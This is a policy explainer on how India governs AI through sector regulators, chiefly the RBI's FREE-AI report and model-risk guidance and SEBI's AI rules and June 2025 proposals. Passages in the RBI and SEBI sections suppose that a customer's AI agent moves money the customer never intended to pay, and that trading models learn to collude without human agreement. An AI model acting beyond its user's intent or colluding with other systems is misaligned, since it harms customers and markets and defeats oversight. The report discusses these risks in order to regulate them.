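# AI rules from India's sector regulators: the RBI's FREE-AI framework, SEBI's AI/ML proposals and ICMR's medical AI guidelines

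## What governs AI in India when there is no AI law?

India has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). A company that builds or uses AI there must follow laws that Parliament passed for other purposes, such as those on information technology, personal data and crime. In some fields, it also answers to the body that oversees the field. Three of these bodies have issued texts on AI. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, supervises banks and other lenders. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates the securities markets. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) funds medical research and issues ethical guidelines for it. Their AI texts range from a binding regulation to a committee's advice, and much of the confusion about Indian AI rules comes from treating them alike.

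India's closest equivalent to an AI law is a set of rules on deepfakes. They are amendments to the information technology rules, in force since 20 February 2026, and the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in India* counts them as the country's first binding duties specific to AI. Platforms must take down AI-generated content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The rules apply only to intermediaries, the legal term for services such as social networks that carry other people's content, so they don't cover a bank's credit model or a hospital's diagnostic tool.

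### A law promised and delayed

Until the end of 2025 the government held that existing law was enough. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), said on 16 December that the government would avoid a new AI law unless one was "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). Three days later the junior minister Jitin Prasada told the upper house of Parliament that a "horizontal" law, one covering every sector, was not required at this stage, according to Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

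Krishnan had changed position within seven months. Krishnan said in July 2026 that existing provisions had coped with deepfakes so far but that it was probably time to look at separate legislation, The Pioneer reported. Krishnan gave no date. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, mainly on AI safety and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warrant a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that the minister named banking, finance and insurance among the sectors adopting AI quickly but set out no duties for them.

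The ministry has delayed its consultation paper, citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (6 December 2026). Parliament next sits for ten days from 21 December, according to Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*. The government has published no AI bill, and one looks very unlikely in that session because the consultation hasn't opened. For now, the arrangement that ministers defended in 2025 remains in operation, although the same ministry no longer thinks it sufficient.

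### The national guidelines of November 2025

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by Balaraman Ravindran, Abhishek Singh, Debjani Ghosh and colleagues, describe that arrangement most fully. MeitY appointed them as a drafting committee in July 2025 and released the final text on 5 November. An earlier draft had drawn more than 2,500 submissions. The guidelines are the committee's recommendations and are not legally binding.

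The committee adapted its seven principles, which it calls sutras, from the August 2025 FREE-AI report (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence) so that they apply in every sector. A separate committee, appointed by the RBI, had written that report for the financial sector. The central bank's advisers therefore wrote the first version of what became national policy, which is unusual for a sector regulator.

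The *India AI Governance Guidelines* centre on regulating the uses of AI, through the regulator of each field, rather than the technology itself. The committee thought that existing law already covers many of the harms. For example, someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, and a developer who trains a model on personal data without consent comes under data protection law. The committee also found possible gaps in the law. India bans prenatal sex determination to prevent sex-selective abortion, and the committee wanted that law reviewed because an AI model that reads radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus.

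Beyond existing law, the committee relied on voluntary codes of practice, technical standards and self-certification by firms. It suggested rewarding firms that adopt these measures, including with public recognition and access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company can test a product under relaxed rules. Some of the measures might later become mandatory, and the sector regulators would then enforce them. The committee left those regulators to monitor harm in their fields, write rules, handle grievances and punish breaches, but advised them to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless necessary. It also proposed a central AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, with the RBI, SEBI and ICMR among the suggested members, and a national database to which firms could report AI incidents without fear of penalties.

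In a statement to Parliament, Prasada said the guidelines do not allow "unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This seems inconsistent with the rest of the statement, in which Prasada confirmed that they create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. Any power to stop a dangerous system has to come from another law.

### What the data protection act adds

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has the widest reach over AI of any existing Indian law. It covers any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data in digital form, whether or not AI does the processing. The organisation needs either the person's consent, given after a clear notice, or another ground listed in the Act. It must keep the data secure, report breaches, erase what it no longer needs and let people correct what it holds. If it is likely to use personal data to make a decision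 about someone, automated or not, it must ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent. Organisations that the government designates as "significant", based on factors such as the amount or sensitivity of the data they handle, must also check that their algorithms do not endanger people's rights. Fines can reach 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion).

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The government notified the implementing rules in November 2025. They brought the provisions on the Data Protection Board, the enforcement body, into force at once but delayed the main duties for eighteen months, to May 2027. Even then, the Act will leave gaps for AI. It exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, and the drafting committee listed as an open question how far that exemption covers model training. The Act also gives people no right to an explanation of an automated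 decision or to human review of it.

### What the three bodies can do

Of the three, the RBI has the most direct control. It licenses banks and can issue binding directions to them under the Banking Regulation Act 1949, and the Reserve Bank of India Act 1934 gives it similar powers over non-bank lenders. It can fine a lender, restrict its business, remove its managers and, as a last resort, cancel its licence. But these powers cover only the RBI's own regulated entities. A regulated entity is a firm that a financial regulator supervises, such as a bank, a non-bank lender or a stockbroker. A software company that sells a credit-scoring model to a bank is not one, so the RBI reaches it indirectly, by telling the bank what to demand from its suppliers.

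SEBI works under the Securities and Exchange Board of India Act 1992. It registers stockbrokers, investment advisers, mutual funds and other market firms, and oversees the exchanges. The Act lets it write regulations with the force of law, which then go before Parliament. SEBI can fine a firm, suspend or cancel its registration, bar it from the market and make it give up unlawful gains.

ICMR has no comparable powers. It is a society funded by the health ministry, and no statute lets it license, fine or inspect a hospital or an AI developer. It can withhold its own research money, but otherwise its guidelines have legal force only where another rule, such as the rules on clinical trials, requires researchers to follow ICMR's ethical standards. The drafting committee's table of institutions, which it calls illustrative, considerably overstates ICMR's powers. It puts ICMR in the same row as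 the RBI and SEBI and assigns them all the same functions, including making and enforcing rules for their sectors.

### From report to binding rule

Even a body with strong powers does not use them every time it publishes something. A committee report is advice to the body that commissioned it, which may adopt all of it or none. In a consultation paper, a regulator sets out rules it is considering and asks for comments, so firms can use the paper to anticipate new rules but don't have to comply with it. Guidance sets out how the issuing body expects people to behave. Departing from it is not in itself an offence, but a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect hard questions at the next inspection, and a researcher who ignores ICMR's may fail to get a study approved. Only directions and regulations made under a statute create duties whose breach is itself grounds for the regulator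 to impose a penalty.

| AI text | Kind of text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| RBI: FREE-AI report (August 2025) | Committee report | None unless the RBI acts on it |
| RBI: model risk guidance (3 December 2026) | Guidance | Supervisory expectation for regulated entities |
| SEBI: responsibility for AI tools (early 2025) | Regulation | Binding on the market firms it covers |
| SEBI: AI and machine learning consultation (June 2025) | Consultation paper | None; a proposal |
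| ICMR: ethical guidelines on AI in healthcare (2023) | Guidance | No penalties of its own |

Only one line of the table is a binding rule, and it belongs to SEBI, not to the RBI with its larger output.

### The argument over regulating by sector

The drafting committee and, through 2025, the ministry's leaders argued for this approach. The committee wanted the regulator that knows each field to choose between an industry code, an advisory and a binding rule, because a lending model and a program that reads chest X-rays go wrong in different ways. The approach also builds on existing supervision. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer from February, lists the RBI, SEBI and the insurance regulator as bodies that already enforce rules on technology, cybersecurity and risk management. Examiners who already visit a bank can also ask about its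 models. Krishnan argued for restraint, saying that India has many laws and another might hinder a young industry.

Regulators can also act faster, because they can issue guidance or directions without waiting for Parliament. When the RBI published its model risk guidance on 3 December 2026, the ministry was still explaining why even a consultation paper had missed its date. But this speed is of limited value if what the regulator issues is not binding.

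Much of the case against this approach comes from the government's own documents. The Press Information Bureau conceded in its February explainer that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable, that it is unclear how liability is divided among the developers, deployers and users of AI, and that people harmed often have no effective way to complain. The drafting committee had pointed to limited regulatory capacity and the lack of a lead regulator for emerging technologies. Vaishnaw, who now wants a law, has argued that the Information Technology Act predates modern AI.

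The lack of duties on model developers is perhaps the most serious of these weaknesses, because it follows from the design. If the state governs only uses, a company that trains a large model and sells access to it has no duties under a sector's AI rules unless it is a regulated entity. The committee proposed amending the Information Technology Act to define the roles of developer and deployer and set out the liability of each. It left open what should happen to developers who fail to take due care.

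Duties and remedies also depend on which regulator is in charge. A bank customer can complain about an automated decision to the RBI's ombudsman, and an investor can use SEBI's complaints system. ICMR has no equivalent for patients, who must try the courts or a consumer commission. The proposed AI Governance Group could bring the regulators' policies closer together, but that would not give patients a new place to complain.

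Some fields have no regulator to coordinate. Suppose a retail chain screens job applications with software that marks down people from certain districts because few past employees came from them. The drafting committee listed biased employment decisions that cost people their livelihoods among the main risks of AI, yet its table of sector regulators covers banking, securities, insurance, telecoms and health, but not employment. The RBI, SEBI and ICMR have no authority over the chain. The Code on Wages 2019 forbids sex discrimination in recruitment, which does not help an applicant rejected because of where they live. From May 2027 the applicant will be able to have wrong data corrected and complain to the Data Protection Board, but any fine will go to the state. No rule requires the chain or its software supplier to test the program for bias or have a person review the rejection.

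## What must banks and lenders do when they use AI?

Unlike the retail chain, a bank that uses similar software to screen loan applicants answers to the RBI. On 3 December 2026 the RBI issued guidance on how banks and other lenders should test, approve and monitor the models they use, including AI. The guidance builds on the FREE-AI report of August 2025 and a narrower draft from 2024.

### The FREE-AI committee and its surveys

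The RBI set up the FREE-AI committee in December 2024 to propose a framework for AI in finance. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired it. The other seven members included a senior official from the IT ministry, a lawyer, and executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India. Three of them, Ravindran, Singh and Ghosh, later helped write the national guidelines, which explains why those guidelines include the sutras. No member represented bank customers. The RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) lists outside meetings with banks, technology firms, consultants and a legal think tank, but none with a consumer group.

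The committee drew on two surveys that the RBI ran in the first half of 2025. One was a short questionnaire to 612 banks and other supervised firms, which together held close to 90% of the sector's assets. The other covered 76 firms in more depth, and RBI staff then interviewed technology chiefs at 55 of them.

Only 127 of the 612 firms, about 21%, used AI or were developing it. Size made a large difference. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks reported any AI, compared with 27% of the non-bank lenders. Even the big banks mostly used simple rule-based models or were at an early stage with more advanced ones. Credit underwriting, which means assessing whether to lend to someone, made up 13.7% of the 583 AI applications the firms were running or building.

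Safeguards were weak at the 127 firms that used AI. Of these, 35% checked their models for bias, and only during development. About 28% kept a person involved in decisions, 18% kept audit logs and 14% ran regular audits. The figures are more than eighteen months old, and adoption has probably grown since. Still, they are a good argument for supervision, because most of these firms kept no log that an examiner could use to reconstruct a decision.

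### What the committee recommended

The seven sutras are: "trust is the foundation"; "people first"; "innovation over restraint"; "fairness and equity"; "accountability"; "understandable by design"; and "safety, resilience and sustainability". "Accountability" means that a firm answers for the decisions of any AI system it deploys, however autonomous. "Innovation over restraint" means that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution. Of the 26 recommendations, 13 promote AI, under the pillars of infrastructure, policy and capacity, and 13 deal with its risks, under governance, protection and assurance.

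The RBI's committee recommended that every lender have a board-approved AI policy that sorts uses by risk. It suggested rating document summaries as low risk, customer chatbots as medium and credit underwriting as high. Lenders would tell customers when they are dealing with AI, let them switch to a person and give them a way to challenge decisions. They would also audit their AI systems, using outside auditors for high-risk or complex uses, and report AI incidents to regulators. The committee also proposed an innovation sandbox with shared data and computing power to help firms experiment. Unlike the usual regulatory sandbox, it would not relax any rules.

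The most contestable proposal was leniency for first errors. The committee reasoned that AI systems are probabilistic and will sometimes fail, so punishing every failure would discourage lenders from using helpful systems. A lender that had followed the prescribed safeguards would get a chance to fix a first failure before facing full supervisory action. It would still have to compensate customers, and it would lose the leniency after repeated breaches or gross negligence. But a borrower rejected by a faulty model may never learn that a model was involved, so compensation depends on the lender finding the error and admitting it. Leniency may make lenders more willing to admit errors, since they would have less reason to fear a fine.

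All of these were recommendations. The RBI's press release, *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025), summarised the committee's approach but did not commit the central bank to any of it.

### From recommendations to guidance

The RBI began work on model risk, the risk of harm from a model that is wrong, misused or out of date, before the committee existed. Its draft circular *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024), issued that August, covered only lending models, such as those that select borrowers, set prices or estimate losses. On 24 June 2026 the RBI (2026) released a draft covering models of every kind and gave the public a month to comment. The new draft cites both the 2024 draft and the FREE-AI report as background.

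The final text followed on 3 December. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that it replaces a chapter on credit risk models in a 2002 guidance note, covers the same firms as the draft, and keeps the main duties on accountability, validation, approval and human oversight. The draft, the RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), goes into much more detail, but the RBI may have changed some of it before December.

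The draft's "kill switch" made headlines in June. The draft lists kill-switch arrangements among the ways to override, suspend or deactivate an AI model. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) put it more strongly, reporting that no AI model should operate unless the lender can shut it down immediately. EconoTimes reports that the final guidance still calls for controls that let people intervene, override, suspend or deactivate. Its report does not mention a kill switch, so it is unclear whether the final guidance uses the term.

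The June draft omits several of the committee's ideas, including leniency for first errors, a duty to report AI incidents to the RBI and a duty to describe AI use in annual reports.

### The steps for every model

A lender first has to identify its models, which may include tools it has never thought of as models. The RBI's draft gives the example of a spreadsheet for pricing loans. Staff enter the type of borrower, the length of the loan, the credit score and the value of the collateral. The spreadsheet then applies interest-rate grids and margin formulas to produce the borrower's interest rate. It counts as a model because its output affects a business decision.

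Under the draft, the lender then records the model in an inventory, listing its owner, developer, validator, intended use and links to other models. The lender should not use a model that isn't in the inventory, and it should keep each entry for at least ten years after retiring the model.

Next, the lender assigns a risk tier. According to EconoTimes, the December guidance bases the tier on the model's importance, complexity and potential effects on consumers and the institution, and lenders should review it at least once a year. Under the RBI's draft, one factor should not cancel another, so a simple formula that prices every loan should not drop to a low tier just because it is simple. For AI, the lender should also consider how heavily it relies on the output and how much the model does on its own.

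People who did not build the model and do not own or use it should then check it. This independent validation covers the data, assumptions, design and performance. Under the draft, lenders do it before deployment, periodically afterwards and whenever they modify the model.

The Risk Management Committee of the Board must then approve any high-risk model, and EconoTimes confirms that this requirement is in the final guidance. The draft lets lenders delegate the approval of other models.

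Once a model is in use, the lender should keep monitoring it and have a fallback, such as manual processing, in case it fails. Under the RBI's draft, a model must go through validation and approval again after any material change. But the lender decides what counts as material, so it could define the term narrowly to avoid repeating these steps.

### The extra duties for AI

AI models go through the same steps, and the draft adds duties specific to them. The Data Security Council of India's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) describes these duties as the draft's most critical provisions.

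Several of the RBI's proposals concern the quality of a model's output. Lenders should set thresholds for explainability, how far people can understand which factors drove a result, and set them higher for models behind important decisions. A lender may still use a model that is not fully explainable, but should test it more, restrict its use and check its outputs against other evidence before relying on them. If a model could treat some groups of customers unfairly, the lender should assess its fairness and recalibrate or redesign it if necessary. Models that generate text need controls against hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. For generative and customer-facing models in particular, the RBI also proposed red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

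Under the draft, a lender should also tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system, explain its limits and let them switch to human assistance on request. These duties apply to systems that customers interact with, such as chatbots, but do not clearly extend to a scoring model that works in the background. A lender could therefore reject an applicant who is never told that AI played a part. The draft does not give that applicant a right to reasons or to a second decision by a person. It does provide that a lender's complaints system should handle grievances about consumer-facing models.

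The final guidance says people should oversee AI systems, with the power to override or stop them, and should review their outputs and decisions for anomalies, EconoTimes reports. Lenders should also guard against decision fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer. This is sensible, because a credit officer who clicks through hundreds of AI recommendations a day provides little protection against errors. The June draft adds that overseers need enough expertise to challenge the model.

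### Example: a credit model from a secretive vendor

Suppose a small non-bank lender buys a credit-scoring model from a software company. The vendor supplies a certificate of accuracy but treats the model's design and training data as trade secrets.

A lender cannot leave the risk of an AI model it buys with the vendor. The RBI's FREE-AI committee took the view in its report that a firm using a bought model in its own operations is not outsourcing, so the firm's own governance and risk policies apply. The December guidance also holds lenders accountable for the outcomes of models they buy.

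Under the RBI's draft, a lender should look into the vendor's credibility, the model's method and the data behind it before buying. The contract should provide enough documentation to validate the model, audit rights for the lender and the RBI, and terms for ending the contract. The draft is not entirely clear about what happens if the vendor refuses to provide the documentation. Its provisions on vendor models call for enough documentation for validation, but its provisions on AI let the lender compensate for inadequate disclosure with measures such as limiting the model's use.

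The lender still needs its own independent validation, even with the vendor's certificate. Its validators can learn a lot about the model without seeing inside it. They could run it on several thousand old loans that the vendor never saw, compare the predicted defaults with the real ones, and check whether people from some districts get worse scores than their repayment justifies. This test would miss some bias, because the old loans don't include applicants the lender turned down.

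The lender enters the model in its inventory and almost certainly puts it in the high tier, since it affects who gets credit. The board's risk committee must then decide whether to approve it. It might allow the model only for small loans, require a credit officer to review every refusal, and have staff check the score against bank statements. If the lender still cannot manage the risk, it should not use the model for lending decisions.

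If the vendor later updates the model, applicants who would have passed before the update may also fail. Under the draft, the lender should assess the effect of any change and revalidate the model if the change is material, but it may not know about the update unless the contract requires the vendor to give notice. The vendor's only reason to disclose more is commercial, since the guidance applies to almost every lender that might buy the model.

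### How firm the duties are

The RBI's draft uses "should" for what it expects lenders to do. It uses "shall" only in the paragraph on how the guidance relates to the RBI's binding directions, which prevail if the two conflict. The draft also sets no penalties or compliance deadline. Skipping validation is therefore not a breach in itself. SEBI, by contrast, put its rule on responsibility for AI tools into a binding regulation.

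The RBI's FREE-AI committee pointed out that the digital lending rules already require lenders to assess borrowers' creditworthiness in an auditable way. A lender that uses a scoring model nobody can examine could therefore be breaking those rules, regardless of the AI guidance.

Some of the draft's wording is too vague to enforce. For example, it states that a lender should not use any model that harms consumers, but doesn't define harm. If harm includes being refused a loan, no credit model would comply.

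The RBI's draft covers eleven categories of firm, from commercial banks to credit information companies, which compile people's borrowing histories. It leaves out companies that run payment systems, even though the FREE-AI committee's terms of reference had included them. Chartis Research's *The RBI's Enterprise-wide MRM Principles* called the draft one of the most comprehensive frameworks of its kind from a banking regulator.

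### The burden on small lenders

The list also includes very small firms. *RBI's Draft Model Risk Management Guidelines, 2026*, a note for non-bank lenders, says the draft applies to these lenders in all four of the RBI's layers, including the lowest. Urban and rural co-operative banks are on the list too. Many of these firms use no AI, but the draft still covers them because their loan-pricing spreadsheets count as models.

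The RBI's draft says lenders should apply the principles in proportion to their size, their complexity and the risk of their models. This helps limit paperwork but is less help with independent validation, which needs someone who can judge the model and had no part in building, owning or using it. A co-operative bank with a handful of staff may not have such a person and would then have to hire one or pay a consultant.

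The FREE-AI committee anticipated this problem. Its report to the RBI proposed shared computing facilities for smaller firms, policy templates and testing toolkits from industry bodies, and lighter compliance for AI that brings poorer people into the banking system. It also suggested that the RBI consider a fund of 50 billion rupees (5,000 crore) for shared infrastructure and innovation. The June draft contains none of this support. Without it, small lenders may well avoid AI or rely even more on vendors' assurances, a reliance the guidance is meant to prevent.

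### The RBI's position and the question of agents

The RBI's leaders want banks to use more AI. In a speech on 11 August 2026, Governor Sanjay Malhotra said that AI could transform the delivery of credit and speed up financial inclusion, and urged banks to shape its use deliberately (IANS, 2026). He described AI as "a capability to be responsibly harnessed" and not merely a risk, and said it could approve borrowers whom people would have turned down, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. *RBI Governor on AI Adoption* (Raj, 2026) reported that he also said final accountability lies with the bank and not the algorithm. This is very close to the FREE-AI committee's position.

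The RBI is also drafting rules for the data that AI models depend on. The draft it published in July 2026 would require each regulated entity to set up a board-level data governance committee, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026).

The largest omission from the June model risk draft is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In 2025, the RBI's FREE-AI committee imagined an agent that collects loan offers from several lenders for a small business, compares them and completes the deal. The committee recommended human oversight for medium- and high-risk tasks. The draft doesn't mention agents, but its provisions on autonomy, access controls and human oversight would at least partly cover an agent that a bank runs itself.

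They do not cover an agent that belongs to the customer. Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. raised this case in a speech that the RBI published on 7 December, four days after the guidance. A customer might ask an AI assistant to analyse a month's spending, and the assistant might then move money using the customer's credentials. The bank's monitoring system may be unable to tell that the customer never intended the payment. Swaminathan said that banks must think beyond conventional model governance and be able to establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits and let customers withdraw the authority, according to Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026). An inventory of the bank's own models would not help, because it would not include the customer's assistant.

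The RBI said in the December guidance that further requirements for AI may follow, EconoTimes reports, but gave no timetable.

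## What has SEBI made binding on AI, and what has it only proposed?

Since 2019 SEBI has required market firms to report the AI systems they use, and since February 2025 a regulation has made each firm solely responsible for what its AI tools produce. In June 2025 SEBI also proposed how firms should test, explain and supervise those tools, but it has not yet made these proposals binding.

### The duty to report AI systems

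SEBI's first step was a circular of 4 January 2019, *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems*, which requires stockbrokers and depository participants (the firms through which investors hold shares electronically) to report their AI/ML systems. The circular is binding because SEBI issued it under its powers in the SEBI Act. SEBI extended the duty to stock exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories later that month and to mutual funds in May, according to *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, a December 2024 memorandum to its board.

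The circular covers systems including neural networks, decision trees, chatbots and systems that adjust themselves from feedback. A broker states on the reporting form whether the system places orders or gives investment advice, whether an outside company helped build it, what the broker claims about it and what stops it from behaving abnormally. SEBI was worried about such claims because most AI systems are black boxes, which makes it easy to exaggerate their financial benefits to investors.

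Brokers originally reported their AI use every quarter. Under the National Stock Exchange (NSE) circular *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2026), members that use algorithmic trading software now report every six months, and other members report once a year. A member that uses no AI must still file a nil report if it made at least one trade in the period. The exchange treats a late report as a breach.

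All this gives SEBI a list of systems but doesn't restrict what they do. A broker describes its own safeguards in a free-text box, and the 2019 circular sets no standard for those safeguards.

SEBI also amended its regulations for investment advisers in December 2024 to make them disclose to clients how far they use AI in giving advice, according to Taxmann's *SEBI Mandates Investment Advisers to Disclose Use of ‘AI Tools’ to Clients* (2024). Guidelines from January 2025 also require research analysts, who publish opinions on securities, to disclose their use of AI, according to Taxmann's *SEBI Mandates IAs and RAs to Disclose Use of ‘AI Tools’* (2025).

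### The sole-responsibility rule

In November 2024 SEBI proposed a rule making firms responsible for the AI they use. Its board approved the rule the next month, according to the law firm Fox Mandal. In a memorandum on the rule, SEBI officials noted that AI had spread to services investors deal with directly, such as order execution and customer service. They expected firms to take deploying AI more seriously if they were responsible for it.

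SEBI notified the amendments on 6 February 2025. The main one took effect four days later as regulation 16C of the *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) Regulations, 2008*. It makes a firm that uses AI/ML tools "solely responsible" for the privacy, security and integrity of investors' data, for the output of the tools it relies on, and for compliance with the law. This applies whether the firm built or bought the tool, and however much it uses the tool. The regulation covers tools that staff use internally as well as those that investors see.

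The rule covers every firm registered under section 12 of the SEBI Act, including stockbrokers, portfolio managers and investment advisers. It also covers the managers of mutual funds, alternative investment funds, and real estate and infrastructure investment trusts. A parallel amendment applies the rule to stock exchanges and clearing corporations, according to AZB & Partners' *SEBI Introduces Provisions in Relation to Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Depositories and Participants) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025) applies it to depositories. None of these provisions covers software vendors, so SEBI, like the RBI, holds firms responsible for the models they buy.

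Because a broker is "solely" responsible, it cannot blame its vendor when a client complains, although it may still be able to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract. The rule also makes no exception for care, so a broker that tested a tool for months is as responsible for a bad result as one that never tested it. Firms have a reason to test their tools, but the rule doesn't indicate how much testing is enough.

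SEBI can punish a breach of regulation 16C with its usual penalties, but it is hard to say what would count as a breach, because the regulation assigns responsibility without requiring firms to do anything specific. SEBI will probably need to show that a firm broke another rule, such as the one on suitable advice, and use 16C to stop the firm from blaming the software.

### The proposals of June 2025

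SEBI set up a working group to fill in the detail. The group studied Indian and foreign guidelines and invited exchanges, brokers and mutual funds to explain how they use AI. SEBI does not mention inviting any investor groups. After its technology committee commented, SEBI published the proposed *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets* on 20 June 2025 and gave the public three weeks to respond. Many of the proposals closely follow a 2021 report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of market regulators.

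Model governance, the first of the paper's five areas, is by far the longest. A firm would need an internal team able to oversee its AI and challenge the results, and a senior manager with technical knowledge who is responsible for it. It would also need a fallback for when a system fails, a way to switch to manual control, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct events in order. People who had no part in developing a system would audit it, and the firm would send their findings to SEBI, along with regular accuracy results for the model. That goes further than the RBI's draft on model risk, which relies on validation inside the lender.

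The second area is disclosure. A firm would tell customers when it uses AI in work that may directly affect them, such as algorithmic trading, portfolio management or advice. It would also explain, in language they can understand, the product's purpose, risks, limitations, fees and accuracy, and the quality of the data behind it. Accuracy is easy enough to report for a model that predicts prices, but it is much less clear what the figure would measure for a chatbot that answers open questions, and SEBI offered no method.

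SEBI proposed that firms first test a model in an environment separate from the live market, under normal and stressed conditions. They would then run it on live traffic before putting it into service, which is known as shadow testing. They would keep monitoring the model after launch, because a model that learns from new data can change its behaviour. Firms would also document the model's logic and keep its inputs and outputs for at least five years.

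On fairness and bias, SEBI proposed that models should not favour one group of clients over another, and that firms should check their data for quality and remove biases. It did not say which differences between groups are unfair. An advice tool that steers older clients towards bonds and younger ones towards shares treats the groups differently, but suitable advice may require that.

The last area, data privacy and cybersecurity, adds the least to what firms must already do. They would write a policy for the data their AI uses, obey existing privacy law, and report breaches and technical glitches under existing rules.

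SEBI used the firmer "shall" for the independent audits and the accuracy reports it would receive, but mostly "should" for testing, fairness and disclosure to customers. If SEBI keeps this wording, its access to information will be more secure than that of investors.

### The lighter regime

Firms would have fewer duties when they use AI for purposes that do not directly affect customers. SEBI gave internal compliance, market surveillance and cybersecurity as examples. Firms would still have to meet the testing and data security requirements and a few of the governance ones, including having a skilled team and carrying out periodic reviews. They would not need the independent audit, the designated senior manager, the detailed logs or the fairness checks.

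The boundary between the regimes is unclear. Surveillance is on SEBI's list of uses for the lighter regime, yet its errors can directly affect customers. If a broker's surveillance system mistakes a client's trades for money laundering and the broker freezes the account, the client cannot sell shares in a falling market. A biased model could also lead brokers to freeze the accounts of some groups more often than others. It would make more sense to classify a system by how its errors could affect customers than by which department runs it.

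SEBI's list of provisions that would apply to lighter uses includes paragraph 5.1(n), but paragraph 5.1 ends at (m). This seems to be a drafting error. SEBI may have meant (m), which requires AI models to comply with existing law.

### Risks to the whole market

In an annex, SEBI listed risks from AI, including some that no single firm can control, and suggested measures against them. These measures are weaker than the paper's other proposals because firms "may refer" to them but don't have to.

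One such risk is dependence on a few providers. If many brokers and exchanges run their systems on the same company's model, a failure at that company could disrupt them all at once. SEBI suggested that firms regularly report the names of their AI vendors so that it could spot growing concentration. The 2019 reporting form asks whether an outside provider was involved but has no separate field for its name. SEBI also suggested encouraging firms to use several suppliers and designating dominant ones as critical. It would then receive more frequent performance results and audit findings on these suppliers' AI, and might monitor the suppliers' own resilience. How it would monitor them is uncertain, since an AI company that only sells to brokers is not a regulated entity.

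The other large risk is herding. If many funds use similar models trained on similar data, bad news could lead them all to sell the same share within seconds. The falling price could then trigger more selling by the models, pushing the price down further. Models could also learn to act together in ways that amount to collusion, without anyone having agreed to it. SEBI suggested that firms use more varied models and data, exchanges watch for herding, and auditors look for signs of collusion. Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price move, would limit the damage.

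The sole-responsibility rule does little about herding. It makes each fund answer for its own model's output, but the harm comes from many funds selling at once, even if each decision is reasonable given what the fund knew. Only someone who can see the whole market could spot the pattern, so the duty on exchanges is probably the most useful of these suggestions.

In the annex, SEBI also suggested watermarks on AI-generated content and public awareness campaigns to counter fake news and deepfakes that move prices. It listed kill switches as a possible safeguard against models that run out of control.

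### Example: a chatbot recommends the wrong share

Suppose a retired client asks a broker's chatbot where to put money set aside for an operation next year. The chatbot runs on a model the broker bought from a software company. It recommends shares in a small company that few people trade. The client buys them, and the shares lose 40% of their value within two months.

Regulation 16C already makes the broker responsible for the recommendation, and the broker cannot send the client to the software company instead. The broker should also have listed the chatbot in its regular AI report, since SEBI named chatbots in the 2019 circular.

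The broker may separately have broken SEBI's regulations for intermediaries, which prohibit a firm from recommending a security to a client who may rely on the advice unless the firm has reasonable grounds to believe the security is suitable. A broker would hardly have such grounds if its chatbot never asked when the client would need the money. The chapter containing this rule also gives firms 45 days to resolve a complaint. It applies to each class of firm only from a date that SEBI notifies, so the client would have to check that it covers brokers.

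The client may also struggle to prove what the chatbot said. The June 2025 proposals would help, because the broker would have to keep the conversation for at least five years. They might also have prevented the loss, since shadow testing could have revealed that the chatbot ignores how soon clients need their money. An independent audit might have caught the fault later. The broker would also have had to tell the client in advance about the chatbot's limitations and accuracy. SEBI now imposes a narrower version of this duty, and only on advisers and analysts.

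### Compensation, complexity and cost

None of the proposals would give that client a new way to get the money back. Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) asked who pays for wrong automated advice and reported experts' warnings that errors, bias and poor oversight could cost small investors money. SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, repeated in August 2026 that firms remain responsible for the tools they use, according to IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026). That principle does not establish how to calculate the loss or what the client must prove. The consultation paper left AI complaints to SEBI's existing system, and the penalties in the intermediaries regulations do not include compensation.

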